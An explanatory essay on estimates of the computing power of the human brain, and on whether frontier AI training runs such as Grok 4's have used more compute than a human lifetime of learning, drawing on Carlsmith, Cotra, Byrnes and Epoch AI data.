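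Going from spiking networks to the metabolome multiplies the number of items by 1,000, the arithmetic per update by 100 and the number of updates by 10. Together these make a factor of a million, but the listed totals differ by ten million. The extra factor of ten comes from the spiking entry, whose factors, as Carlsmith noticed, multiply to 10^19 rather than the listed 10^18. The electrophysiology entry is ambiguous. It lists 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, which would give 10^21, but its listed total of 10^22 requires 1,000 FLOP for each of ten updates per millisecond.

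The spiking-network figure is higher than Carlsmith's main range mostly because the model keeps updating idle synapses. If it did its 10 FLOP only when a spike arrived, it would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's firing rates. The figures of 10^22 and 10^25 are higher because they include biology that Carlsmith's calculation leaves out.

### How much detail is necessary?

Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on the levels from spiking networks to the metabolome because of an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where most participants expected an emulation to need a level in this range. Two people were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought some elements might need to be modelled at the level of protein complexes, at least at first. Carlsmith warns that people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are a highly selected group.

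The poll was also about the first successful emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet have had the chance to remove parts and see what still works. Some of the compute required at the higher levels is therefore due to not knowing which details can be left out. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details matter. The features they list as uncertain include gap junctions, specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons).

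Simplification works when a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of its small-scale behaviour, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A physicist can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, and a programmer can emulate a computer's logic without calculating the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones too. The brain might have it at the level of the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry. But in some experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decision, so small events in the brain can sometimes have large effects.

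Experts often disagree because they start from opposite assumptions. Carlsmith found that some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for a reason to add to it, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that anything can be left out. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, told him that with so much uncertainty it was best to focus on the most conservative estimate. That may be sensible for someone planning an emulation, who needs a large enough computer, but it is a poor way to choose a best guess because a worst-case estimate is meant to be too high.

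### Proteins, microtubules and dendrites

Some authors reach high figures by arguing that a neuron is itself a complicated computer. AI Impacts reports that published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. It had not reviewed these estimates and wrote that some did not appear credible even on the surface. The lowest is the bottom of a range that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated by scaling up from the retina. The highest comes from Jack Tuszynski, who counted switching in microtubules, the tiny tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton, and treated the states of their building blocks as bits that could change every nanosecond.

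Even the reported numbers are unreliable at this end of the range. Sandberg and Bostrom convert Tuszynski's estimate to 10^28 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith lists it as 10^21. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested in 2002 that each protein molecule in the brain might count as a processor. Sandberg and Bostrom give his estimate as 10^23, and Carlsmith gives it as 10^21. Thagard also makes an arithmetic error in the passage Carlsmith quotes, where he multiplies a billion proteins by 100 billion neurons and gets 10^17 instead of 10^20.

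A larger problem is that counting proteins does not show that each one does useful computation. Many keep the cell alive or pass along the same signal as others. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg calls Thagard's claim a strong one and tests it against speech recognition. A single graphics chip of the time could transcribe speech fairly well. If Thagard's figure were right, that chip had about a hundred-billionth of a brain's computing power, and speech surely takes up a larger share of the brain than that.

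The evidence for computation in the dendrites is better. In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He relied heavily on dendritic spikes, which are bursts of voltage within a single branch. These spikes can strengthen the signals in neighbouring branches and help make the whole neuron fire. Dettmers argued that one neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used for images, and compared the effect of dendritic spikes to a step in these networks that keeps the strongest of several neighbouring signals.

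The brain's abilities could require less computation than Dettmers estimated, though he called his estimate a lower bound because it left out proteins, changes in gene activity and the computation needed for learning. He acknowledged that a method of solving the equations with much less computation can reproduce the activity of real neurons, but he chose convolution because programmers know how to train networks that use it. He also thought that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, far above the rates that the brain's energy supply seems to allow.

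Other estimates allow less for dendrites. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil gave an upper limit of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating a personality. He allowed 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse, partly to cover interactions between a neuron's inputs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10^16 FLOP/s and notes that including dendrites, and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia, would raise it by orders of magnitude.

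### Imitating a single neuron

In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure a neuron's complexity by training a deep network to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex. They gave the model many patterns of synaptic input and trained the network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model would fire. The network needed seven layers to do this accurately. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let charged particles into the cell more readily when the surrounding dendrite is already active. When they removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

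Running the seven-layer network in real time takes roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. With one such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

The experiment measured how much computation it takes to imitate the cell, which can be far more than it takes to do the same job directly, as with Byrnes's simulated calculator. It therefore doesn't show that each neuron contributes a deep network's worth of computation to thought. Artificial networks may be badly suited to imitating dendrites.

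The network also had to predict the timing of every spike, even when the exact timing might make no difference to the rest of the brain. The researchers chose the input patterns. Neuroscientists cannot yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they do not know which patterns occur in a living brain. If the real patterns are simpler, a much smaller network might be enough. The target was itself a computer model, so the result also depends on how well that model describes real cells.

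Pyramidal cells are also more elaborate than most neurons. About 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only about four dendrites each. But if only the quarter of neurons outside the cerebellum needed the full network, the total would still be about 2×10^20 FLOP/s.

The experiment shows that a realistic neuron can do more than add up its inputs, and there is some evidence that brains use this ability. Dettmers cites research in which dendritic spikes in the visual system responded to an object's orientation. It is still unclear how much arithmetic would replace what the dendrites contribute. Byrnes prefers a theory in which they perform a few simple logical operations, which would take less than 1 FLOP per spike. He and Beniaguev's team both account for dendrites, but the amounts of compute they suggest are many orders of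 magnitude apart. Byrnes estimates the compute needed for a guessed function, while Beniaguev's team measured the compute a network needs to copy a cell whose function is unknown.

### The 2025 estimate of up to 1.72 exaFLOP/s

Compute estimates can depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give a high estimate of 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. They count 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike for adding up the inputs from all of a neuron's synapses, then multiply by 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second per neuron.

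Those are maximum firing rates, which Ma and Guo calculated from the refractory period, the brief recovery time after a spike during which a neuron cannot fire again. No brain has enough energy to sustain them. Ma and Guo use the common method of counting signals at synapses. At Carlsmith's average firing rates, it gives about 9×10^12 to 9×10^14 FLOP/s, in line with other estimates that use it.

Ma and Guo use a different method to reach their headline figure of 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They estimate that the brain can store 7.48×10^18 bytes and assume that it processes all of them every 50 milliseconds, with each operation using three 64-bit numbers. For the storage estimate, they assume that neurons can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5×10^-44 seconds. But they also suggest that the real resolution of neurons may be between an attosecond and a picosecond (10^-18 to 10^-12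 seconds), which is at least 10^25 times coarser. Their more conservative storage figure of 8.24×10^15 bytes would lower the result to about 7×10^15 FLOP/s.

### The Landauer limit

Physics provides a way to test the highest figures. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must use at least *kT* ln 2 joules of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is:

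1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit

A brain that spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits could therefore erase at most:

20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6×10^22 operations per second, but he uses 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what Landauer's formula gives at body temperature.

Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Ordinary arithmetic erases information, since someone who adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 can no longer tell which numbers went in. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more than about 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Performing 10^25 would take at least 30,000 watts, or 1,500 times the brain's power supply. On this assumption, the metabolome figure can only be what a computer would need to simulate the brain, not what the brain itself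 performs. The electrophysiology figure of 10^22 is also slightly over the limit, since it would take about 30 watts.

The real ceiling is probably lower. If each operation erased 32 bits, the limit would be about 2×10^20 FLOP/s. The brain also uses much of its energy for other purposes, such as maintaining its cells. Ma and Guo estimate that about 3 watts are available for computing and communication, which would be enough to erase 10^21 bits per second.

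The limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. A reversible computer could in principle keep enough information to run every step backwards, and could then perform many operations for each bit it erased. Sandberg mentions quantum computing as another way around the limit, but notes that correcting errors also takes energy. Neither seems likely in a warm, noisy brain. Still, the ceiling depends on an assumption about how brains compute as well as on the laws of physics.

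Being under the limit is only weak support for an estimate, since any smaller estimate would be under it too. Ma and Guo calculate that computing at their headline rate would take at least 2.37 watts if each operation erased 128 bits. Because this is close to 3 watts, they conclude that the brain is 79% efficient and that their estimate is reasonable. Sandberg used a model in which neurons lose about one bit per spike, and estimated that the whole brain loses only 10^11 bits per second. By that estimate, the brain uses about a hundred billion times more energy than the minimum.

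The limit caps what the brain does, but a digital computer may need more operations to do the same thing, which is a more serious problem for the overhang argument. Some physical processes erase little information but take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. A reader of AI Impacts' survey gave the example of a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand smaller ones. Simulating them in real time takes a powerful computer, although they do no more meaningful computation than a simple early microprocessor. If thought depended on processes like this, matching it could take more FLOP/s than the brain's energy use would suggest.

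Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the limit allows. Several, but not all, of the experts he consulted were quite confident of this. He was also persuaded by some related arguments that do not depend directly on Landauer's principle, and his other methods mostly gave lower numbers.

### Enough, least and emulation cost

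Three quantities are easy to confuse: an amount of computation that would be enough to match human performance, the amount needed to emulate a brain, and the least amount that could match human performance. A good enough emulation would perform as well as a person, so the amount it needs would also be enough. The least amount cannot be higher than either of the others, but it could be far lower.

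A high estimate of the compute needed to emulate the brain, such as 10^25 FLOP/s, therefore does not support the case for a large overhang. That case needs evidence that a small amount of compute is enough to match human abilities.

The same figure is also consistent with a large overhang, in which a better algorithm needs only 10^13 FLOP/s to run and 10^22 FLOP to learn as much as a person does. To rule that out, a critic would have to show that no program could match a person with so little compute. The compute needed to emulate a brain doesn't show this, because it doesn't set a minimum for other programs. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is required.

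Data about brains could help establish a minimum if brains were close to the best possible design. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he expected that the brain performs at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible, and that these tasks use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. Sandberg expects the opposite for AI in general. He argues that the amount of computation behind human thought may have little to do with the amount a machine needs, because a program could work directly with high-level ideas instead of billions of neural signals. In his view, the brain proves only that a system with its efficiency can exist, and other systems could be far more or far less efficient.

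Later papers sometimes conflate these quantities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith's four methods as converging on 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s of computation "occurring in the human brain". But Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is probably enough to match the brain's task performance, and that more than 10^21 is unlikely to be needed. Treating these figures as two ends of a measurement makes 10^18 look like a natural middle value, though it is a thousand times his best guess. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) does distinguish matching human abilities from modelling the brain's cells, and takes 10^15 from Carlsmith as the compute needed to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way.

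### Carlsmith's probabilities

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance on tasks if somebody wrote suitable software for it. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. These probabilities are his personal judgements, and he stresses that the field has no consensus.

His appendix gives further probabilities for the type of brain model behind his best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s. That figure is a median, so he thinks such a model is about as likely to need more computation as less. He chose this type of model because it best fits the evidence from counting signals between cells. He did not give similar probabilities for the least computation that could match a brain, which would have meant answering further questions. A program that did not have to resemble a brain might need less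 computation than such a model.

He thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than even, that 10^15 is too little. But he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%, so the chance that matching a person takes the 10^22 of electrophysiology-level emulation, or the 10^25 of metabolome-level emulation, must be lower still.

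## Have frontier training runs used more compute than a human lifetime of learning?

Frontier training runs have used more compute than a human lifetime of learning if 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, and almost certainly have not if it takes 10^20. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, would need about 500 lifetimes of learning, at 30 years each, to do that much computation. At 10^18 FLOP/s, it would need about 15 years.

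### How long is a lifetime of learning?

The usual lifetime-learning budget covers 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, so a brain compute estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP.

The budget is a total number of operations, so it doesn't depend on how quickly a machine performs them. Ajeya Cotra, who also used 30 years, called them "subjective years" because a simulated brain running ten times faster than a real one would live through them in three calendar years. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) compares the budget with the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days.

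Thirty years is a generous estimate of how long a person needs to reach general intelligence. Counting only the first 18 years gives 5.7×10^8 seconds, and leaving out eight hours of sleep a night reduces that to 3.8×10^8. Byrnes remarks that the smartest 15-year-olds are better programmers than most adults, and they have not spent every minute learning. Fifteen years of waking hours come to 3.2×10^8 seconds, a third of the usual 30-year figure. Counting a whole life of 80 years would give 2.5×10^9 seconds.

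There is a good case for including sleep, since the brain keeps signalling during sleep and a model's training compute includes every operation the chips perform, useful or not. Compared with using a round 10^9 seconds, none of these choices changes the compute budget by more than a factor of about three, while the choice of brain estimate changes it by a factor of a trillion.

### The largest known runs

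Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026. Dividing a model's training compute by the lifetime-learning budget gives its *compute ratio*, the number of human lifetimes of learning that the same compute would cover. The *break-even rate* is the brain compute estimate at which this ratio equals one. For Grok 4 it is:

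5×10^26 FLOP ÷ 10^9 seconds = 5×10^17 FLOP/s

| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime-learning budget (FLOP) | Early run known to exceed it | Compute ratio for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 50,000 |
| 10^14 | 10^23 | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | GPT-4 (2023) | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | Grok 3 (2025) | 5 |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | None | 0.5 |
| 10^22 | 10^31 | None | 0.00005 |
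| 10^25 | 10^34 | None | 0.00000005 |

AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, so its break-even rate was 1.6×10^14 FLOP/s. Cotra counted AlphaStar as the most compute-intensive run of 2019, so developers must have passed 10^24 FLOP between then and GPT-4. GPT-4's break-even rate is 2×10^16 FLOP/s, and Epoch AI also lists Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra among the models known to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime's worth of compute is 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) with an estimate above that.

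The learning period affects the answer only for brain estimates close to the break-even rate. At 10^18 FLOP/s, for example, 18 years of waking hours would take 3.8×10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4 used, while 30 years would take twice as much as Grok 4. At 10^15 or 10^22 FLOP/s, no reasonable learning period changes the answer.

The budgets for 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s are based on the compute needed to emulate a brain. Grok 4's training fell far short of them, but it may still have used more compute than a machine needs to learn what a person learns.

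Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026), and the break-even rate has grown in proportion. The middle scenario in Epoch's 2025 projections has training compute growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use a cluster of chips costing about $200 billion. Five years of that growth, starting from Grok 4, would produce a run of about 10^30 FLOP and a break-even rate of about 10^21 FLOP/s. Simulating 30 years of a brain at 10^22 FLOP/s would still take ten times as much compute as that run.

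### Capable models that used less

The most capable model does not have to come from the largest training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

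For a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the compute ratio is below 100 if matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and below 1 if it takes 10^17 FLOP/s. At the higher estimate, some of the leading models of 2026 learned with less computation than a person does, although Grok 3 and Grok 4 used more. Proponents of a large overhang who rely on the upper part of Carlsmith's range therefore cannot assume that every frontier model has used more compute than a human lifetime of learning.

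McCandlish's statement covers most but not all of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with larger runs for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable. He guessed that training Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, which would put its break-even rate at 3×10^17 FLOP/s, a little below Grok 4's.

### Could an undisclosed run be much larger?

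Leading companies have unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November. McCandlish's figure applies only to released models, so an internal model could have used much more compute.

The size of existing data centres gives a rough ceiling. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identify the largest as Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An H100 can perform up to 1.979×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Chips lose time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of their top speed. In 100 days,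 roughly the time GPT-4 took to train, the whole site could perform:

1.5×10^6 × 1.979×10^15 × 0.4 × 8.6×10^6 seconds ≈ 10^28 FLOP

Training with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit numbers, would give about 5×10^27 FLOP. A secret run that took over the largest data centre for 100 days could therefore have used 10 to 20 times as much compute as Grok 4. The break-even rate would rise to between 5×10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s.

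A calculation for an earlier site gives similar results. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 70 in the time the original took. Those 70 runs would total 1.4×10^27 FLOP, nearly three times Grok 4's total. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than double Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, enough for at least 2.8×10^27 FLOP in the same time at 16-bit precision.

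A longer run could use more compute, but chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer who starts later can benefit from both. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs longer than about nine months not worthwhile. A nine-month run at Colossus 2 using 8-bit numbers would use nearly 3×10^28 FLOP, giving a break-even rate of 3×10^19 FLOP/s. Nobody is likely to have finished such a run by December 2026, because the largest data centre Epoch knew of earlier in the year had less than half of Colossus 2's present capacity. A developer could also spread one run over several sites, so the nine-month total isn't a strict limit.

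Actual runs are probably well below the ceiling, because companies need their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips when OpenAI had about 500,000. Such a run would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". The company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Nesov expects Anthropic to start training its next, larger model in January 2027, and guesses that the run will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That would raise the break-even rate to 1.5×10^18 FLOP/s, three times the present figure.

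Undisclosed runs therefore make the comparison uncertain for brain estimates from about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. They don't change the answer at 10^15 FLOP/s, where known runs already far exceed the compute of a human lifetime of learning, or at 10^22 FLOP/s, where even the nine-month run would reach only about 1/300 of it.

### How likely is it that a run has passed the human budget?

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. Grok 4's break-even rate is 500 times that, so on his view its training probably exceeded the human budget.

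He did not give a probability that 5×10^17 is enough, but it can be roughly estimated from those he gave for 10^15 and 10^21. The lowest values that fit his statements are a 50% chance that 10^15 is enough and a 90% chance that 10^21 is. If the probability rises evenly with each order of magnitude between them, it reaches 68% at 5×10^17. Since both starting values are minimums, 70% or somewhat more is a fair reading of his view. The same calculation for a hypothetical secret run of 10^28 FLOP, twenty times larger than any known run, gives 77%, only about nine percentage points higher than 68%.

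These percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, particularly Carlsmith's very uncertain allowance for learning. They also assume a rate of computation that would be enough to match a brain. If a better program could match it with less, the human budget would be smaller and Grok 4 would have exceeded it by more.

### The childhood milestone of 2018

Researchers were making this comparison before large language models dominated AI. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months. AlphaGo Zero was the largest at the time. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked when the largest experiments would use more compute than it would take to simulate a human brain for an 18-year childhood if this trend continued.

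AI Impacts had collected estimates of the brain's computing speed from 3×10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. Over 18 years, these rates give totals from 1.7×10^22 to 5.7×10^33 FLOP, with a median of 5.7×10^26. AlphaGo Zero had already used about nine times the lowest total. Carey calculated that if the trend continued, experiments would reach the median total within 3.5 years, or around the end of 2021. He thought the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, because costs were rising about tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and would eventually exceed what even the US government could spend on one experiment.

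Growth slowed well before that. Doubling every 3.5 months means growing nearly elevenfold a year, roughly twice the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Grok 4, released in 2025, still fell slightly short of Carey's median.

Carey equated the median of 10^18 FLOP per second with a simulation using Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, but he made an arithmetic error. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1.2 million FLOP per second each, which gives 1.2×10^17, not 10^18. At the corrected rate, an 18-year childhood takes about 7×10^25 FLOP, and Grok 3's training run used more than that.

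Carey wrote that an AI passing the milestone would also need a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge, and similar data to reach an adult's intellect. He also considered an AI that learns more slowly than people do. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to surpass the best human players, which at an hour a game would be 285 years of nonstop play. Running a brain-sized system for 285 years would take about 16 times as much compute as a childhood, or 9×10^27 FLOP at the median estimate. That is close to the maximum Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days.

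### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report used this comparison, which it called the *lifetime anchor*, as one of four ways to forecast the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with world-changing effects. Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s by 30 years of learning to get 10^24 FLOP. She then applied a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for human-engineered systems being less efficient than brains, which put the median at about 10^27 FLOP.

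One reason for the extra factor was that many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that human technologies tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to produce than their natural counterparts, and to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy in operation. Cotra treated a lifetime of learning as the production of a mind.

Even with the factor, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast. She thought that for the anchor to hold, a transformative model would probably have to run on about 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, at least a thousand times less than Carlsmith's median for the brain. It would also have to learn from tasks that gave feedback within about 1 to 10 seconds. She doubted that engineers had found designs so much more efficient than natural selection's, and she expected important abilities to require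 practice on much longer tasks.

Her other objection was that the lifetime anchor made transformative AI implausibly cheap to train. In 2019, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million. Even with the factor of 1,000, the anchor implied a large probability that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had produced such a system. Cotra took this as strong evidence against the hypothesis and removed the cases that needed very little compute.

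Byrnes replied that these objections apply to deep learning, while he expects a different algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. Until someone discovers it, no company can train it, however cheap the training would be. He also thought the extra factor of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figures already describe computer chips. Byrnes estimated that a chip-based brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much as a real brain.

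The charge of double counting is fair for the hardware, but Cotra's factor also covered the learning algorithm. A chip could perform each operation well and still need a thousand times as many operations because its program learned inefficiently. The data requirements of existing models were evidence of this inefficiency. Byrnes answered that a brain-like algorithm would need about as much data as a brain. That follows from his assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone will find such an algorithm.

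He expected the factor to be well below 1 once programmers had refined it. For example, some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing activity round in a loop, and a program could replace such a circuit with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. If much of the brain could be simplified this way, a human lifetime of learning would take less than 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4's training run would have used more than 500 lifetimes' worth of compute.

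### What larger runs have tested

Training compute has grown about 5,000-fold since AlphaStar, and Grok 4 used 5×10^26 FLOP, half of the lifetime anchor's median. Algorithms have also improved since 2020, so that much compute now achieves more than Cotra assumed in her starting figures. Developers have therefore carried out much of the experiment that she argued they could afford. The result depends on how transformative the resulting models are, which has to be judged by their abilities rather than their compute.

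If Carlsmith's median is about right, these runs show that developers can now use a human lifetime's compute to train a model. Lack of compute is then a poor explanation for where such a model still falls short of a person. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, GPT-4 used 20 times a lifetime's compute, so if an 18-year-old could learn something that GPT-4 could not, the difference would have to come from one of Carey's other conditions: a better algorithm, more built-in knowledge or more suitable data. But if the brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, GPT-4 used only 2% of a lifetime's compute, and too little compute could explain the same failures. We can't tell which explanation is right from GPT-4's training compute or its failures.

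Larger runs are an even weaker test of Byrnes's view. He expects a different algorithm to reach AGI with little compute, so the failure of an enormous deep-learning run to reach AGI would not be evidence against him. A success would be evidence against him, because he expects LLMs never to become AGI, but it would not show whether another algorithm could have done the same with a thousandth of the compute.

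## Does using more compute show that deep learning is less efficient?

Using more compute shows that deep learning is less efficient only if the extra compute adds no capability. The efficiency gap between a model and a person is the ratio of the compute they would need to reach the same capability. It equals the ratio of the compute they actually used if they end up equally capable, but otherwise the two ratios can be very different.

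If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, for example, training Grok 4 used as much compute as 500 human lifetimes. If Grok 4 is less capable than a person, deep learning would need even more compute to match a person, so the brain is more than 500 times as efficient. If Grok 4 is more capable, a smaller run could have matched a person, so the brain is less than 500 times as efficient, and deep learning could even be more efficient than the brain.

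If a brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took about half as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime. When a model uses less compute than a person and also learns less, we can't tell from that which method is better.

| The model's ability | If it used more compute than a person | If it used less |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than a person | The gap is larger than the ratio | Nothing follows |
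| Equal | The gap equals the ratio | Deep learning is more efficient |
| Stronger | The gap is smaller than the ratio, and may be below 1 | Deep learning is more efficient, by more than the ratio suggests |
| Stronger at some things, weaker at others | Each ability has its own gap | Each ability has its own gap |

The table is based on the assumption that a larger run of the same kind would produce a more capable model. Byrnes doubts this for LLMs, which he expects never to reach AGI. If he is right, no amount of compute would bring an LLM to human-level generality, so the compute gap at that level is not finite.

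### The mixed evidence of 2026

The models of late 2026 belong in the last row. In June 2025 Byrnes could still use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier mathematical setting and moving to one where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a key suggestion in the later part of the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof the next day, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's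 models have also helped solve long-standing problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its researchers gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

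For proving theorems, these results suggest that the efficiency gap is smaller than the compute ratio, since many mathematicians had spent their careers on the problem without success. But Claude had a mathematician's help, and its search for a proof took computation that isn't counted in training compute. For the work of an Epoch researcher, the results suggest that the gap is larger than the ratio, if the models used more than a lifetime's compute and still fell short.

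The answer also depends on which person the model has to match. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the level of an employee. Contractors and employees have much the same brains and have lived for similar lengths of time, so a brain compute estimate is the same for both. The answer depends on the choice of test as well. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, and the gap between a model and a person can vary across tests in the same way.

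### One model, many professions

A single training run teaches a model some law, medicine, programming and hundreds of other subjects. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the essayist Gwern wrote that no living person would come close to an LLM on the range of questions used to test it, although experts still usually beat it in their own specialities.

Suppose a model used 500 human lifetimes of compute and learned 500 professions. A person would need fewer than 500 lifetimes to learn them all, because someone who changes professions doesn't have to relearn general skills such as language. If every profession shares the same first 25 years of learning and then takes five more, one person would need 25 + 500 × 5 = 2,525 years, or about 84 lifetimes of 30 years. The model would then be about 6 times less efficient than a person, rather than 500 times. These numbers are invented,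 and the gap would be larger if the model learned each profession only superficially, but the breadth of what a model learns could plausibly explain much of a large compute ratio.

Patel gives a reason to doubt that models use more compute only because they learn more professions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, even after a model has finished its general training. A model practising by trial and error may also use compute on hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, where a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. If learning each additional profession takes a model far more compute than it takes an educated person, deep learning is inefficient at learning professions, however many it learns. Companies can accept this inefficiency because they spread the cost of training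 over billions of sessions.

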